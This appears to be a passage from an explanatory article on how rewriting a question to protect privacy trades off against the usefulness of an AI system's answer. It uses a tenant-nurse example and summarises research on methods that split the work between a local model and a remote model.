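| Version | What a system can still infer | What the answer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The job, the night shifts, the rented home, the coming baby and the wish to avoid an argument | Almost nothing |
| 2 | The rented home, the broken boiler, the silent landlord and some urgency | Advice that fits around night shifts, a tactful approach, and the baby as a reason to hurry |
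| 3 | An interest in heating repairs, which a tenant, a landlord or a law student might have | Also what to do when a landlord stops replying |

The first rewrite removes only the informal style, and the second removes most of the facts that would help a manager or landlord recognise the writer. The third barely indicates that the writer has a problem, but the answer to it would be as general as a leaflet.

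Neutral wording can also make it harder for a system to choose the right repair law, which varies between countries. The original never names a country, but its British phrasing would help. The more neutral the wording, the more the writer needs to state the country. Adding "in England", where about 58 million people live, reveals about 7 bits of information, which is more than the job reveals if one adult in 50 is a nurse. For most people in this position, the second version with the country added would probably be the best compromise.

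### Why a useful question has to reveal something

Two people who send the same question to a system that knows nothing else about them will get the same answer, apart from random variation. If they need different advice, either their questions must differ, which gives the system evidence about who is asking, or the answer must cover both situations. An answer that covers every situation soon becomes long, since five yes-or-no circumstances that affect one another make 32 cases.

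*Need to Know* (2026) tests rewriting methods by separating the sensitive details that a task needs from those it doesn't. A good rewriter can remove the unneeded details but has to keep the others. Someone who asks "Can I take ibuprofen with lithium?" reveals that they, or someone they are asking for, may be taking a drug that doctors mainly prescribe for bipolar disorder. Without the word "lithium", nobody could answer the question. A tenant who asks whether they have to pay a renewal fee can hide their name, job and writing style, but not that they are unsure of the rule.

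People can avoid part of this trade-off by doing some of the work on their own device. In Salemi and Zamani's method, a remote model drafts an answer and a local model corrects it using the person's history. This achieved 90 to 96% of the quality achieved by sending the relevant history to the remote model. The company still receives the question, but the method leaked only 1.5 to 3.5% more than sending the question alone.

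The local model can also remove identifying details before it sends a question. *P2Skill* (2026) tested this on real users' questions, and its best version sent fewer identifying details than any other method it compared that sent text to a remote model. Answering entirely on the device sent nothing and preserved quality more often, so a person may not need the remote system for some questions.

*Ask Without Telling* (2026) goes further by disguising the task. For example, a local model turns a problem about medical supplies into a mathematical one, gives it a different story, and sends the disguised version to the remote model. The local model then translates the advice back. This can work when the answer depends on the problem's structure rather than its subject. The nurse's question depends on the law on landlords and boilers, so a different story would probably get an answer about the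 wrong law.
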